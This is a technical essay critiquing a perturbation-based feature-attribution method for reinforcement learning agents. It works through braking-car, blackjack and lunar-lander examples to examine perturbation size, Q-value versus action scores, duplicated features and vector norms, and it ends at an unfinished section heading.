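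The paper gives conflicting values for δ, which can be checked against the width of the window. If the car brakes as hard as it accelerates and stops at the endpoint, the road is as long as the distance the car would cover at top speed in the roughly 312 steps before the switch. The window extends about ten steps to either side, so δ should be about 3 per cent of the road. Neither stated value fits if it is a fraction of the range, since 0.1 would give a window of more than 60 steps and 0.01 would give about six. However, the appendix on this problem describes δ as 0.1 "after normalization". If that means a tenth of a standard deviation, the window would be 18 to 23 steps wide, depending on how long the car cruises at top speed. This seems the most likely reading, since the actual window is about 20 steps wide.

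For a threshold policy, the advice to make δ as small as feasible conflicts with the appendix's warning that a perturbation can be too small to change the action. It seems better to choose a δ with a meaning of its own, such as the typical error of the distance sensor. A non-zero score then means that an ordinary sensor error could have changed this decision.

It would also be better not to divide by δ, because the policy doesn't change anywhere at the rate that a score of 2e/δ implies. The non-linearity measure described in *fmeffects* can quantify this mismatch. For a step across a single jump, the measure is at most 0.67, when the threshold is halfway along the step, and it is negative when the threshold is in the first or last 21 per cent.

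### How common threshold policies are

Trained agents often behave much like a car with one switching point. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) studied simulated robots that could choose any action within a range. Standard policies draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution, which they replaced with one that allowed only the two extremes of each action. Across four learning algorithms, the restricted agents generally did about as well as the originals.

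The unrestricted agents also tended to choose extreme actions after training, particularly in tasks with a robotic finger, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. In a task with a pole on a cart, the agent used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to balance it.

The reward partly explains this. Seyde and colleagues use a result from optimal control theory for systems in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly. If the reward doesn't penalize actions, the best action depends only on the sign of a quantity calculated from the state, so it jumps from one extreme to the other when the sign changes. A penalty proportional to the size of the action adds a third option, doing nothing. With a penalty proportional to the square of the action, the best policy is generally not bang-bang. Whether the same robot's score settles as δ shrinks could therefore depend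 on whether its designer penalized energy use.

A neural network with a continuous output can only approximate a jump with a steep change over a short interval. If the action moves from e to −e over an interval of width w, the score reaches a limit of about 2e/w once δ is well below w. That limit depends on how sharply the network happened to learn the switch, so two agents that drive almost identically could have very different peak scores.

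### Dividing by the highest score in the run

Wang and colleagues suggest dividing every score by the highest in the run. In the car problem, this makes the peak's height 1 for every δ, removing a dependence that came only from the division by δ.

Normalisation does not change the width. At step 306, the car is about six steps from switching. The normalised score of the remaining distance is 1, the highest possible value, with the reported δ, and 0 with half that δ. The score in effect shows only whether the threshold lies within δ of the current state. This is reasonable to report, but a reader needs to know δ to understand it. Leaving out the division by δ would give the same information without requiring the rest of the run. Another option is to report the distance to the threshold, as *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) does by defining importance through the smallest change that alters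 the output.

Dividing by the highest score can even make a score depend on δ when it did not before. Suppose the car also adjusted its acceleration smoothly to the slope of the road, with a raw score of 0.1 at any perturbation size. Divided by the reported highest score of 0.502, that becomes 0.20. With a δ one tenth as large, the highest score is 5.02 and the slope's score becomes 0.02. The car responds to the slope exactly as before, but on the chart the slope would seem hardly to matter. If δ is so small that no decision in the original problem crosses the threshold, the highest score is zero and the division is impossible.

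### Two features with the same information

Distance travelled (X) and distance remaining (D) add up to the length of the road, so either one determines the other. The policy depends only on D. A plain perturbation of X leaves D unchanged, so the action stays the same and X scores zero at every step. A counterfactual perturbation of X moves the car forward by δ, which reduces D by δ and can trigger the brakes. X then gets the same score as D. The previous step's distance travelled gets that score too, because a car that was further along one step ago is also further along now.

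Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, since the car's position physically causes the measured distance to the end. As in the irrigation example, the causal score is about the world rather than the policy's inputs. The policy needs a working measurement of D to drive normally, but not one of X.

As in the one-step example, the result also depends on the direction of the arrow. If the car measured D by radar and calculated X from it, the arrow would run from D to X, and the causal score of X would also be zero. A counterfactual perturbation of D doesn't change X, so it produces a state that is impossible on this road but would be ordinary if the obstacle were slightly closer.

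Researchers disagree about how an explanation should treat features like these. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* discusses an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. The plain score of X satisfies this axiom, but the causal score does not. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) sets a nearly opposite standard, under which two features that carry the same information should have interchangeable scores. It argues that a reliable method should not arbitrarily favour one of them, and that many methods based on changing one feature at a time do so. In the car's case, however, the preference for D isn't arbitrary, because D is the only one of the two that the policy reads.

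Duplicates cause a further problem if someone turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Near the switch, the remaining distance has a share of 1 under plain perturbation. Under the causal method its share is 1/2, because X scores the same, or 1/3 if the list also includes the previous step's distance travelled. A reader could conclude that the remaining distance matters only moderately, although it alone determines the action.

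The duplicates also reduce the weights of unrelated features. Suppose the car responded to a traffic light with the same raw score as the remaining distance. The light would have half the weight if the list included one distance, but only a quarter if it included all three.

*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes a related effect that arises during training. In a digit-recognition task, adding copies of a feature lowered its importance, and with five or more copies it became the least important feature. The information is spread across the copies, so each copy's own score goes down. In the car problem, the raw scores stay at 0.502, and only the division by the sum lowers the weights. In another of the book's tasks, where the answer depends on two features jointly, copying one feature raised the importance of the other, whereas in the car problem the traffic light would lose weight.

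*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) avoids dilution by scoring each feature by the largest contribution it makes when added to any set of the other features. Some of those sets don't contain the duplicate, so adding or removing a duplicate doesn't change any score. But the scores no longer add up to a fixed total. For the car, the simplest solution is to treat the distances as one feature before calculating shares, or to report the raw scores and say which features are duplicates.

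### Two meanings of a zero score

A score of zero can mean that the policy ignores a feature, or that the perturbation was too small to change the action. Wang and colleagues point out this ambiguity, and the car run contains both cases. The current velocity scores zero because the policy doesn't use it. The remaining distance is the only feature the policy uses, but it also scores zero for most of the run, including at step 100, because the perturbation is too small to change the action.

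The previous step's velocity is a less obvious case. Wang and colleagues report a score of zero for it throughout the run, but under their equations of motion it can affect the action, because a faster car gets further in one time step and may cross the threshold sooner. Raising the previous velocity by a tenth of top speed moves the car forward by only about a tenth of one step's travel. There is about a one in five chance that at least one decision in the run falls close enough to the threshold for such a change, up or down, to matter. If one did, the previous velocity could score as high as the distances for that decision. The appendix calls the importance of the remaining features "negligible", which is more accurate than zero.

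*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much stronger negative result for another class of methods, those whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the separate scores. For any such score and any local behaviour, some model has both, so a user can't determine from the score alone whether the model responds to small changes in the feature. The theorem doesn't apply to the score of Wang and colleagues, which lacks these properties and comes from changing the feature near the actual state.

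If a feature scores zero in both directions, the agent takes the same action at the feature's original value, at δ above it and at δ below it. For a policy with a single threshold, the threshold is therefore more than δ away. With several thresholds, the action could change and change back within δ, and the score would still be zero.

Repeating the calculation with larger perturbations can distinguish the two meanings. If the car accelerates all the way to the switch, the threshold is half the road away at the start, 45 per cent of the road away at step 100 and 18 per cent away at step 250. A perturbation of the remaining distance changes the action once it exceeds those values, while no perturbation of the current velocity does. However, large perturbations may produce states that the agent never encounters. Wang and colleagues instead measure the change in the Q-value, which can shift even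 when the action stays the same.

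## Blackjack and the choice between action and value

Wang and colleagues compare action scores with Q-value scores on a simplified game of blackjack, in which the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The state has three features: the total of the player's hand, the dealer's one visible card, and whether the player has a usable ace (one that can count as 11 without taking the total past 21). The agent can hit (draw a card) or stick (stop drawing). After the agent sticks, the dealer draws until reaching at least 17. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The deck is infinite, so earlier cards don't affect later ones.

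The agent learned by Monte Carlo control. It played many games, averaged the results that followed each action in each state, and came to prefer the action with the higher average. These averages are its Q-values. The boundary between states where it hits and states where it sticks works like the car's braking threshold.

### Scoring the value

The Q-value score has the same form as the action score, but it measures the change in value:

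Q-value score = | Q(counterfactual state, counterfactual action) − Q(actual state, actual action) | ÷ δ

Both the state and the action can change in the first term. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the score measures how much the highest Q-value changes, whichever action has it.

In the game that Wang and colleagues plot, the action score of the hand is zero at most steps because changing the hand by one point rarely changes the choice. The Q-value scores show an influence even at steps where the action stays the same. These scores are highest at the first step, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its closeness to the decision boundary. The ace seems to be an exception, since they report that its score peaks at steps 2 and 5, where flipping it changes the best action. They consider the Q-value scores more reasonable in this game because the hand is obviously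 crucial to the decision.

This can be checked by hand using exact values from Zirbel (2001), *Optimal stopping of Markov chains or How to play Blackjack*, which gives the value of sticking and the value of best play for every total and dealer's card. Zirbel's casino rules match the simplified game when the dealer shows a card from 2 to 9. Because the scores below use these exact values, they are those of a perfectly trained agent and may differ somewhat from those of Wang and colleagues' agent.

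Suppose the player has 17 without a usable ace and the dealer shows a 7. If the player sticks, the dealer goes bust with probability 0.262 and beats 17 with probability 0.369, so sticking is worth −0.107. If the player hits, nine of the thirteen card ranks take the total past 21. Hitting is worth −0.483, so the agent sticks.

| Feature | Action score | Q-value score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand (17) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
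| Dealer's card (7) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Usable ace (no) | 1 | 0.16 |

The ace ranks first by one measure and last by the other. With a usable ace, the player can draw to 17 without risk of going bust, so the value of hitting rises by 0.54 to +0.054 and the agent hits. The best available value rises by only 0.16, because the agent could already get −0.107 by sticking. The Q-value score therefore leaves out most of the improvement in hitting that changed the decision.

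### Steps of different kinds

Wang and colleagues perturb the features by different amounts. They change the hand total and the dealer's card by one point, the smallest legal step, and flip the ace feature. According to Gymnasium's *Blackjack*, the documentation for the current version of the game environment, the hand total runs from 4 to 21 and the dealer's card from 1 (an ace) to 10. One point is a seventeenth of the hand's range and a ninth of the dealer's, while a flip covers the ace feature's whole range. Flipping it at a total of 17 amounts to replacing a ten and a seven with an ace and a six.

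Setting δ = 1 for every feature hides this difference. The table gives the Q-value scores for a hand of 14 without a usable ace against a dealer's 8, first per smallest step and then per full range. The second score is the first divided by the step as a fraction of the feature's range.

| Feature | Per smallest step | Share | Per full range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
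| Dealer's card | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Usable ace | 0.385 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The ace drops from first place to last. Neither column is wrong. The first compares the effects of the smallest changes the rules allow, while the second extrapolates a one-point effect over the whole range, which poorly predicts the effect of a large change in the hand. It seems better to state the comparison in words, for example that having a usable ace would matter about eight times as much as a one-point change in the hand.

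Averaging over the two directions creates another difference. Against a 7, lowering a hand of 17 by one point makes the agent hit, but raising it changes nothing, so the hand's action score is 0.5. The ace can change in only one direction, so its score is 1 with no averaging. The ace leads the hand in the action column entirely because of the averaging. If Wang and colleagues took the larger of the two directions' scores instead, the features would tie.

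Even a one-point step can change the value a lot. If the player has 20 and the dealer shows a 2, raising the dealer's card to 3 changes the value by 0.01. Lowering it by one turns it into an ace, the best card a dealer can show, and changes the value by 0.49. The ace is coded as 1, which puts it next to the 2, although in play it is much closer to a ten. Flipping the usable-ace feature can also produce a state that never occurs, such as a hand of 8 with a usable ace, since any hand with a usable ace totals at least 12.

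The previous action is also a binary feature, and Wang and colleagues report that earlier actions matter more the closer they are to the decision being explained. But the only alternative to hitting is sticking, which ends the game, so if the agent had stuck earlier, there would have been no later decision to explain. No recorded game contains a decision after a stick, so the fitted causal model seems to have extrapolated these scores.

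### Near the decision boundary

A high Q-value score does not necessarily mean the decision is close to changing. The table gives the hand's scores for several totals without a usable ace, all against a dealer's 7. The last column is the value of hitting minus the value of sticking.

| Hand | Best action | Action score | Q-value score | Hit minus stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Hit | 0 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
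| 14 | Hit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 16 | Hit | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 17 | Stick | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| 18 | Stick | 0 | 0.36 | −0.99 |
| 20 | Stick | 0 | 0.15 | −1.63 |

The Q-value score peaks at 17, the boundary. However, it is twice as high at 18 as at 16, even though one point can change the action at 16 but not at 18. It is also high at 12, because the next card can bust a player with 12 but not a player with 11. This greatly affects the expected result, but the agent hits in both cases.

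The Q-value score has an advantage when two actions are almost equally good. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026) mentions 16 against a 10 as such a case. In Zirbel's tables, hitting there is worth −0.5752 and sticking −0.5758, so an agent that learns from sampled games could easily get the order wrong. The action score of the hand at 17 is 0.5 if the agent hits on 16 and 0 if it sticks, while the Q-value score hardly changes.

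### Larger perturbations

Wang and colleagues also repeat the blackjack calculation with larger perturbations. They find that the curves keep a similar general shape, although they expected a strong effect because the smallest step is one point and the range is at most 21. They conclude that the method is robust.

This is weak evidence for the ranking of features. Each curve shows one feature's score over the steps of a game, and the curves can keep their shapes while one drops below another. Wang and colleagues give no rank correlation or other measure of whether the order of features stays the same at each step. They also leave out the ace, whose score can't shrink with δ because there is only one way to flip it. For 17 against a 7, the exact Q-value scores are:

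| Points added or subtracted | Hand | Dealer's card | Usable ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The hand scores higher than the dealer's card throughout, so testing only those two features would show a stable order. But the ace overtakes the dealer's card at two points and the hand at four points, where the hand's score falls to 0.15.

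### A feature that changes only the value

In another appendix, Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the Q-value score picks the wrong feature. An agent makes one decision. It observes S₁ and S₂, both between −1 and 1, chooses an action a between −1 and 1, and receives the reward

R = 100·S₂ + a·S₁

The agent can't affect the first term. To make the second as large as possible, it chooses a = 1 if S₁ is zero or positive and a = −1 if S₁ is negative. The best action depends only on the sign of S₁. Because the game ends after one decision, the Q-value is the reward.

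When S₁ = 0.5 and S₂ = 0.2, a = 1 and the Q-value is 20.5. Raising S₁ by 0.01 raises the Q-value by 0.01, for a score of 1. Raising S₂ by 0.01 raises it by 1, for a score of 100. S₂'s share of the total is therefore 100/101, or about 99 per cent, although the policy ignores S₂. The size of this error is arbitrary, because replacing 100 with 1,000 would raise the share to 99.9 per cent without changing the agent's behaviour.

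The action score of S₂ is always zero. Wang and colleagues say that the action score correctly identifies S₁ as more important, but with small perturbations this holds only near S₁ = 0. At S₁ = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the downward step changes the action from 1 to −1 and the upward step leaves it unchanged, so the average score is 100 and S₁ has all the weight. At S₁ = 0.5 with the same δ, perturbing either feature leaves the action unchanged, so both scores are zero and each feature's share of the weight is undefined.

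The Q-value score of S₁ is lower near the boundary. Under the best policy, the second term of the reward equals the absolute value of S₁. Moving from 0.005 to −0.005 leaves this term unchanged because the agent switches its action. The score for the downward step is therefore 0, and the average over both directions is 0.5 instead of 1. So the peak near the boundary in blackjack is not a general property of Q-value scores.

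Comparing the values of two actions removes S₂:

Q(a = 1) − Q(a = −1) = (100·S₂ + S₁) − (100·S₂ − S₁) = 2·S₁

Changing S₂ does not affect this difference. Changing S₁ by δ changes it by 2δ, so S₁ has a score of 2 and all of the weight, at any distance from the boundary and for any δ. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) uses the same cancellation to learn models for choosing actions. It treats two predictive models as equivalent for a decision if they differ by the same amount for every action, since such a difference can't affect which action is best.

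The problem also arises outside constructed examples. Wang and colleagues mention crop pests, which reduce the harvest but don't affect how much the agent should irrigate. The same problem has come up in research on Shapley values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that applying them to a value function explains the function's predictions but not the agent's behaviour. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly treats behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes as separate things to explain.

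### Action scores by default

Wang and colleagues recommend action scores by default and Q-value scores as a supplement. This is sensible where at least one action score is non-zero. In the constructed example, it stops a user from concluding that S₂ drives the decision when S₁ is near zero. But if S₁ is spread evenly over its range and δ is 0.01, only 1 per cent of states have a non-zero action score. In the other 99 per cent, the action scores don't show which feature matters, and a user who turns to the Q-value scores finds 99 per cent of the weight on S₂.

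Blackjack has a milder version of this problem. For a hand of 14 against a dealer's 8, all three action scores are zero. The Q-value score puts the dealer's card slightly ahead of the hand, at 0.055 against 0.047, partly because a stronger dealer's card makes both hitting and sticking worse. If the score instead measures the change in the difference between the two Q-values, the dealer's card falls to 0.021 and the hand stays at 0.047, which reverses their order.

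That difference seems a better supplement when the question is why the agent chose one action over another. For 17 against a 7, the ace scores 0.54 and the hand 0.53, and these are the two features whose smallest step can change the action. The dealer's card still scores 0.20. The size of the difference is also useful. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier method that uses the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values to measure how much the choice of action matters in a state. At 18 against a 7 the gap is 0.99, and taking away one point would reduce it to 0.38, so the agent would still stick. The hand's action score is zero here, which shows neither the size of the gap nor the reduction.

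The ordinary Q-value score is still useful to a player who wants to know what affects the chance of winning, but it shouldn't be used to explain the choice of action.

Measuring the difference requires a reliable Q-value for the action that the agent did not take. An agent that almost never hits on 18 has few games from which to learn what hitting there is worth. Song trained agents with three methods on a fuller casino game with 4,600 decision states, and the best agent chose the optimal action in only 46 per cent of them. Song attributes this partly to states that rarely come up. The game of Wang and colleagues has only about 280 states, so their agent had an easier task, but rarely tried actions would still have the least certain values. With more than two actions, one must also decide which alternatives to compare with the chosen one. SARFA, a saliency method for game-playing agents,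 addresses this problem.

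## Lunar lander and the choice of norm

Wang and colleagues also apply their method to a simulated moon landing, where the agent chooses among four actions. With that many actions, the scores can depend on how one turns an action into numbers and measures the difference between two actions.

A small craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for the current version, lists eight state variables: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and two binary variables for whether each leg touches the ground. At each step the agent does nothing or fires the left, main or right engine. It earns points for getting closer to the pad, slowing down and staying upright. It loses 0.3 points for each frame the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame a side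 engine fires. It gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash.

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the eight state variables as input and outputs a Q-value for each command. The agent picks the command with the highest Q-value.

### Three phases of one landing

Wang and colleagues plot the scores for one landing and find three peaks, which they match to three phases of the flight.

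| Phase | Steps | What the agent mainly does | Features that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | 0–70 | Falls and corrects its angle | Angle, angular velocity, horizontal velocity |
| Adjustment | 70–170 | Fires the main engine to slow its descent | Vertical velocity, whose score rises |
| Touchdown | 170 to the end | Steadies its angle and speed | Horizontal position and horizontal velocity |

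The free-fall result makes mechanical sense. The main engine pushes along the craft's own axis, so the agent has to tilt the craft to cancel a sideways drift. The simulation's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, contains a hand-written pilot that steers towards an angle equal to the horizontal velocity plus half the horizontal position, up to 0.4 radians. A sensible controller can therefore rely on the features that Wang and colleagues find, although this doesn't prove that their DQN does.

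Their explanation of the touchdown phase is less convincing. They say that horizontal position and velocity score highly because a change in either would probably make the craft miss the landing zone. That explains why these features affect the expected reward, but not why they affect the choice of engine.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the lander's scores are action scores or Q-value scores, but their sensitivity analysis suggests Q-values. They repeat the calculation with different perturbation sizes, leaving out the two leg variables, and report that the curves keep the same general trend while their values and exact shape vary slightly. Action scores should vary more, because when a perturbation switches the command, halving δ doubles the score, as it did for the braking car. A graded output such as Q-values would explain the small changes, but so would normalising the curves.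 Wang and colleagues conclude that the result is robust to δ, but as in blackjack, they don't report whether the features keep their order at each step.

Wang and colleagues fit the causal model's equations by linear regression to about 25,000 samples from 100 landings. If the equation for the action were linear too, each feature's score would be the same at every step and the curves would have no peaks. The curves do have peaks, so the scores probably come from the DQN itself, with the regression supplying only the relations between features.

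The causal scores differ from the plain ones only for the two positions and the angle, because only these features can also affect the action through the legs. The angle's causal score is higher, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the agent actively manages its landing angle. But a linear regression is a poor model of leg contact, because a leg either touches the ground or doesn't. In the regression, a small tilt changes the contact value by the same amount, say from 0 to 0.02, whether the craft is far above the moon or just over the pad. High up, a small tilt can't bring a leg to the ground, and a contact value of 0.02 is impossible at any height. Unless Wang and colleagues rounded these values, which they don't mention doing, the extra score for the angle during free fall is an artefact of the regression.

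The lander also illustrates the problem with ranges. Its current version widened the documented range from ±1.5 to ±2.5 for positions and from ±5 to ±10 for velocities, although the craft flies exactly as before. A δ of 1 per cent of the range grows from 0.03 to 0.05 for a position and from 0.10 to 0.20 for a velocity. For small steps, the score per full range therefore rises by two thirds for the positions and doubles for the velocities.

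### Turning four commands into numbers

The formula of Wang and colleagues allows any vector norm, but they define an action as a single real number. The choice of norm then does not affect the weights, as with the amount of irrigation water, because any norm of a single number is its absolute value times a constant, which normalisation cancels.

The method of converting the four commands into a single number does matter. The Farama Foundation numbers them 0 for nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If these numbers are subtracted, a switch from nothing to the right engine counts three times as much as a switch from nothing to the left engine, although the two engines are mirror images. In the documentation of DI-engine, a software platform for reinforcement learning, the side engines are numbered the other way round, which reverses the result.

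| Switch | Difference with the Farama numbers | Difference with the DI-engine numbers | Difference with one-hot codes (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to left engine | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Nothing to main engine | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Nothing to right engine | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Left engine to right engine | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

Suppose that changing the angle makes the agent fire the right engine instead of doing nothing, and changing the horizontal velocity makes it fire the left one. With the same δ for both features, the angle has 75 per cent of the weight under one numbering of the commands and 25 per cent under the other. Wang and colleagues don't say how they encode the commands. According to the journal version, their code is in a supplementary file, where a reader could check.

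The last column of the table uses one-hot codes, which represent a command as a list of four numbers with a 1 in that command's position and 0 elsewhere. Any switch between commands changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so its size is always 2 under L1, 1.41 under L2 and 1 under L∞. The three norms therefore give the same weights, and the false order disappears. However, the score then depends only on whether the command changed. A switch from the left engine to the right one counts as much as a switch from the left engine to nothing, and a perturbation that almost changes the command scores zero.

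Probabilities and Q-values give graded responses. A DQN already outputs four Q-values, but a norm of their changes also counts any change that all four share. Suppose that moving the craft away from the pad lowers all four by 10, while tilting it raises one by 3 and lowers another by 3. The L1, L2 and L∞ norms are 40, 20 and 10 for the move and 6, 4.2 and 3 for the tilt, but only the tilt can change which command has the highest Q-value. Subtracting the average change from all four entries removes the shared part, much as taking the difference between two Q-values did in blackjack.

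Another way to remove it is to convert the Q-values to probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax divides each Q-value by a constant called the temperature and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the result. Adding the same amount to all four Q-values leaves the probabilities unchanged. But this method also requires choosing a temperature. A very low temperature puts almost all the probability on the best command, so the output is close to a one-hot code. At a very high temperature, the change in each probability is nearly proportional to the change in its Q-value minus the average change across all four.

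### A ranking that depends on the norm

Suppose an agent for the lander outputs these probabilities, and that the same perturbation size applied to two features, X and Y, changes them as follows:

| | Nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After changing X | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After changing Y | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

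The response to X is (0.30, −0.30, 0, 0), a large change in two commands. The response to Y is (0.20, 0.20, −0.20, −0.20), a smaller change in each of the four.

| Norm | Size of response to X | Size of response to Y | X's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| L2 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| L∞ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Y ranks first under L1, and X ranks first under the other two norms. The agent, state and perturbation are the same in every row. L2 makes the features look almost equally important, and a reader who saw only that row could not tell that the other norms disagree by so much.

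Half the L1 norm is the total probability that moves from some commands to others, which is 0.30 for X and 0.40 for Y. If the agent samples its command from the probabilities, this is the smallest share of decisions that the change could alter. The L∞ norm is the largest change in the probability of any one command. The L2 norm has no equally simple interpretation, which seems a reason not to use it by default for probabilities.

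If the agent always takes the most probable command, only X affects the command in this example. Changing X makes the agent do nothing instead of firing the left engine, while changing Y makes the left engine an even clearer choice. L∞ ranks X first, but none of the three norms measures whether the command changes, so one has to check that separately. A third feature that moves the probabilities to (0, 0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has the same L1 and L∞ scores as X, yet it doubles the probability of the left engine, so the command stays the same. A fourth feature that moves them to (0.20, 0.27, 0.28, 0.25) makes the main engine the most probable command, although its score is a tenth of X's under all three norms.

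### How large a lead is safe

The three norms can't disagree without limit. For any list of k numbers,

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1, L1 ≤ √k · L2, and L2 ≤ √k · L∞.

The square of L2 is the sum of the squared entries, which is at least the largest of those squares, so L2 is at least L∞. Squaring L1 gives the same sum plus products that can't be negative, so L1 is at least L2. The square of L2 has k terms, none larger than the square of L∞, so L2 is at most √k times L∞. The average of the absolute values can't exceed the square root of the average square, so L1/k is at most L2/√k, and therefore L1 is at most √k times L2.

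Now suppose that feature A's L2 score is more than √k times feature B's. Then

L1 of A ≥ L2 of A > √k · L2 of B ≥ L1 of B

L∞ of A ≥ (L2 of A) / √k > L2 of B ≥ L∞ of B

so A stays ahead under both other norms. The same steps show that a lead of more than k times under L1 guarantees a lead under L∞, and the reverse. These results also hold for scores averaged over an upward and a downward step, because each inequality holds for both steps.

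With four commands, √k is 2. In the example, X's L2 score is only 1.06 times Y's, so the L2 ranking was not guaranteed to hold under L1. In general, no factor smaller than √k would guarantee it. The responses (c, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have L2 sizes c and 2, and L1 sizes c and 4, so the first is larger under L1 only if c is more than 4, which is twice the second's L2 size.

Somewhat smaller leads are enough for probabilities, because their changes add up to zero and so can't be concentrated in a single entry. For four commands, an L2 lead of more than √3, or about 1.73, guarantees the same order under all three norms. A lead of more than 2 under either L1 or L∞ guarantees the same order under the other.

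With two commands, as in blackjack, the response always has the form (d, −d), so the norm can't affect the weights. With three, L1 is exactly twice L∞, because the entry that moves in the opposite direction to the other two equals their sum in magnitude. The lander has four commands, which is therefore the smallest number for which L1 and L∞ can rank features differently on the basis of probabilities. The guarantee becomes less useful as the number of outputs grows. With 100 general outputs, one feature would need an L2 score more than ten times another's for the guarantee to apply.

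### Continuous throttles

In another version of the lander, the agent sets two throttles, each between −1 and 1. One controls the main engine, which is off below 0 and runs at 50 to 100 per cent power from 0 to 1. The other controls the side engines, which are off between −0.5 and 0.5. The left engine fires below −0.5 and the right one fires above 0.5, with power rising from 50 to 100 per cent towards the ends of the range.

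If the policy is smooth and the perturbation is small, the raw score for feature i is approximately the norm of column i of the Jacobian, the table of slopes with a row for each output and a column for each feature. Changing feature i by a small δ changes the action by approximately δ times column i, and dividing by δ leaves the column. For counterfactual perturbations, the slopes must include the feature's effects on the action through other features.

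Suppose that, with the main engine and one side engine running, a unit of vertical velocity changes the main throttle by 0.5 and doesn't change the lateral throttle. A unit of angle changes the main throttle by 0.1 and the lateral throttle by 0.8. The angle scores higher under every norm. Its L2 score is 0.81 against 0.50, a ratio of 1.61, which is above the √2 that guarantees this ranking for two outputs.

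This guarantee doesn't cover a change in the units of the action. According to *lunar_lander.py*, the main engine's push at full power averages 13 × 4/30 = 1.73, and a side engine's averages 0.6 × 12/30 = 0.24. In the range where the engines fire, one unit of the main throttle adds half of full power, which increases the push by 0.87 and the fuel penalty per frame by 0.15. One unit of the lateral throttle adds all of full power, which increases the push by 0.24 and the fuel penalty per frame by 0.03. The table gives the L2 scores after converting the throttles to these units.

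| Unit of the action | Vertical velocity | Angle | Share of vertical velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle setting | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Push on the craft | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Fuel cost | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.73 |

Vertical velocity moves from second place to first when throttle is converted to push, because a unit of the main throttle produces much more push than a unit of the lateral one. Normalising the scores doesn't undo this, because the conversion multiplies only one component of each response by the larger factor. Push isn't a neutral unit either, since the side engines mainly rotate the craft and someone would have to decide how much rotation equals a given push.

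The dead zones also make the measured response differ from the change in engine power. Changing the lateral throttle from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a response of 0.2, although neither side engine fires. Changing the main throttle from −0.01 to 0.01 gives a response of only 0.02, but it starts the main engine at half power. Measuring engine power instead of the throttle setting would correct both discrepancies.

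The same difficulty arises in robotics. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) measures how sensitive a robot arm's policy is to a region of the camera image by altering the region and recording the change in the predicted actions. Each action consists of three movements, three rotations and the state of the gripper. If the movements were in metres and the gripper state were coded as 0 or 1, closing the gripper would count as much in the norm as moving the arm one metre.

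Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, explicitly set how much an error in angle counts relative to an error in position. Their agents follow spoken-style instructions through buildings with the commands forward, left, right and stop. Makowski and colleagues compare where the agent would end up and which way it would face, rather than command numbers, which would impose a false order on the commands. They add the error in position to λ times the error in angle, where λ is the length of one forward step divided by the size of one turning step.

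However, the weighting still depends on the unit of length, because their formula squares the position error but not the angle error. With a forward step of 0.25 metres, an endpoint that is off by one step along one coordinate adds 0.031, since the formula averages the squares over two coordinates. A heading that is off by one turning step adds 0.25, eight times as much. In centimetres, the same errors add 312.5 and 25, so the position error counts for more.

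### Separate weights for each output

One can avoid these choices by reporting separate weights for each output, here the main engine and the side engines. Vertical velocity then has 83 per cent of the weight for the main throttle and none for the lateral throttle, where the angle has all of it. Changing the unit of a throttle does not change these shares. Each response is a single number, so no norm is needed and the sign can be kept.

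Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) take this approach in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They explain the probability of each action separately, and for continuous actions they explain the policy's average action. In one of their examples, a self-driving car turns right at a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. Either piece of information is enough to identify the turn, and each adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right and subtracts 0.25 from the probability of turning left.

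For the lander, a separate score for each command would show that changing X moves 0.30 of probability from the left engine to doing nothing, which is more informative than any of the three norms. However, eight features and four commands give a long list of 32 numbers per decision, and policies with more outputs would need a summary. It is shorter to report only the chosen command, whose probability falls by 0.30 when X changes and rises by 0.20 when Y changes. The signs show whether changing a feature weakens or strengthens the choice.

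### Norms over parts of the input

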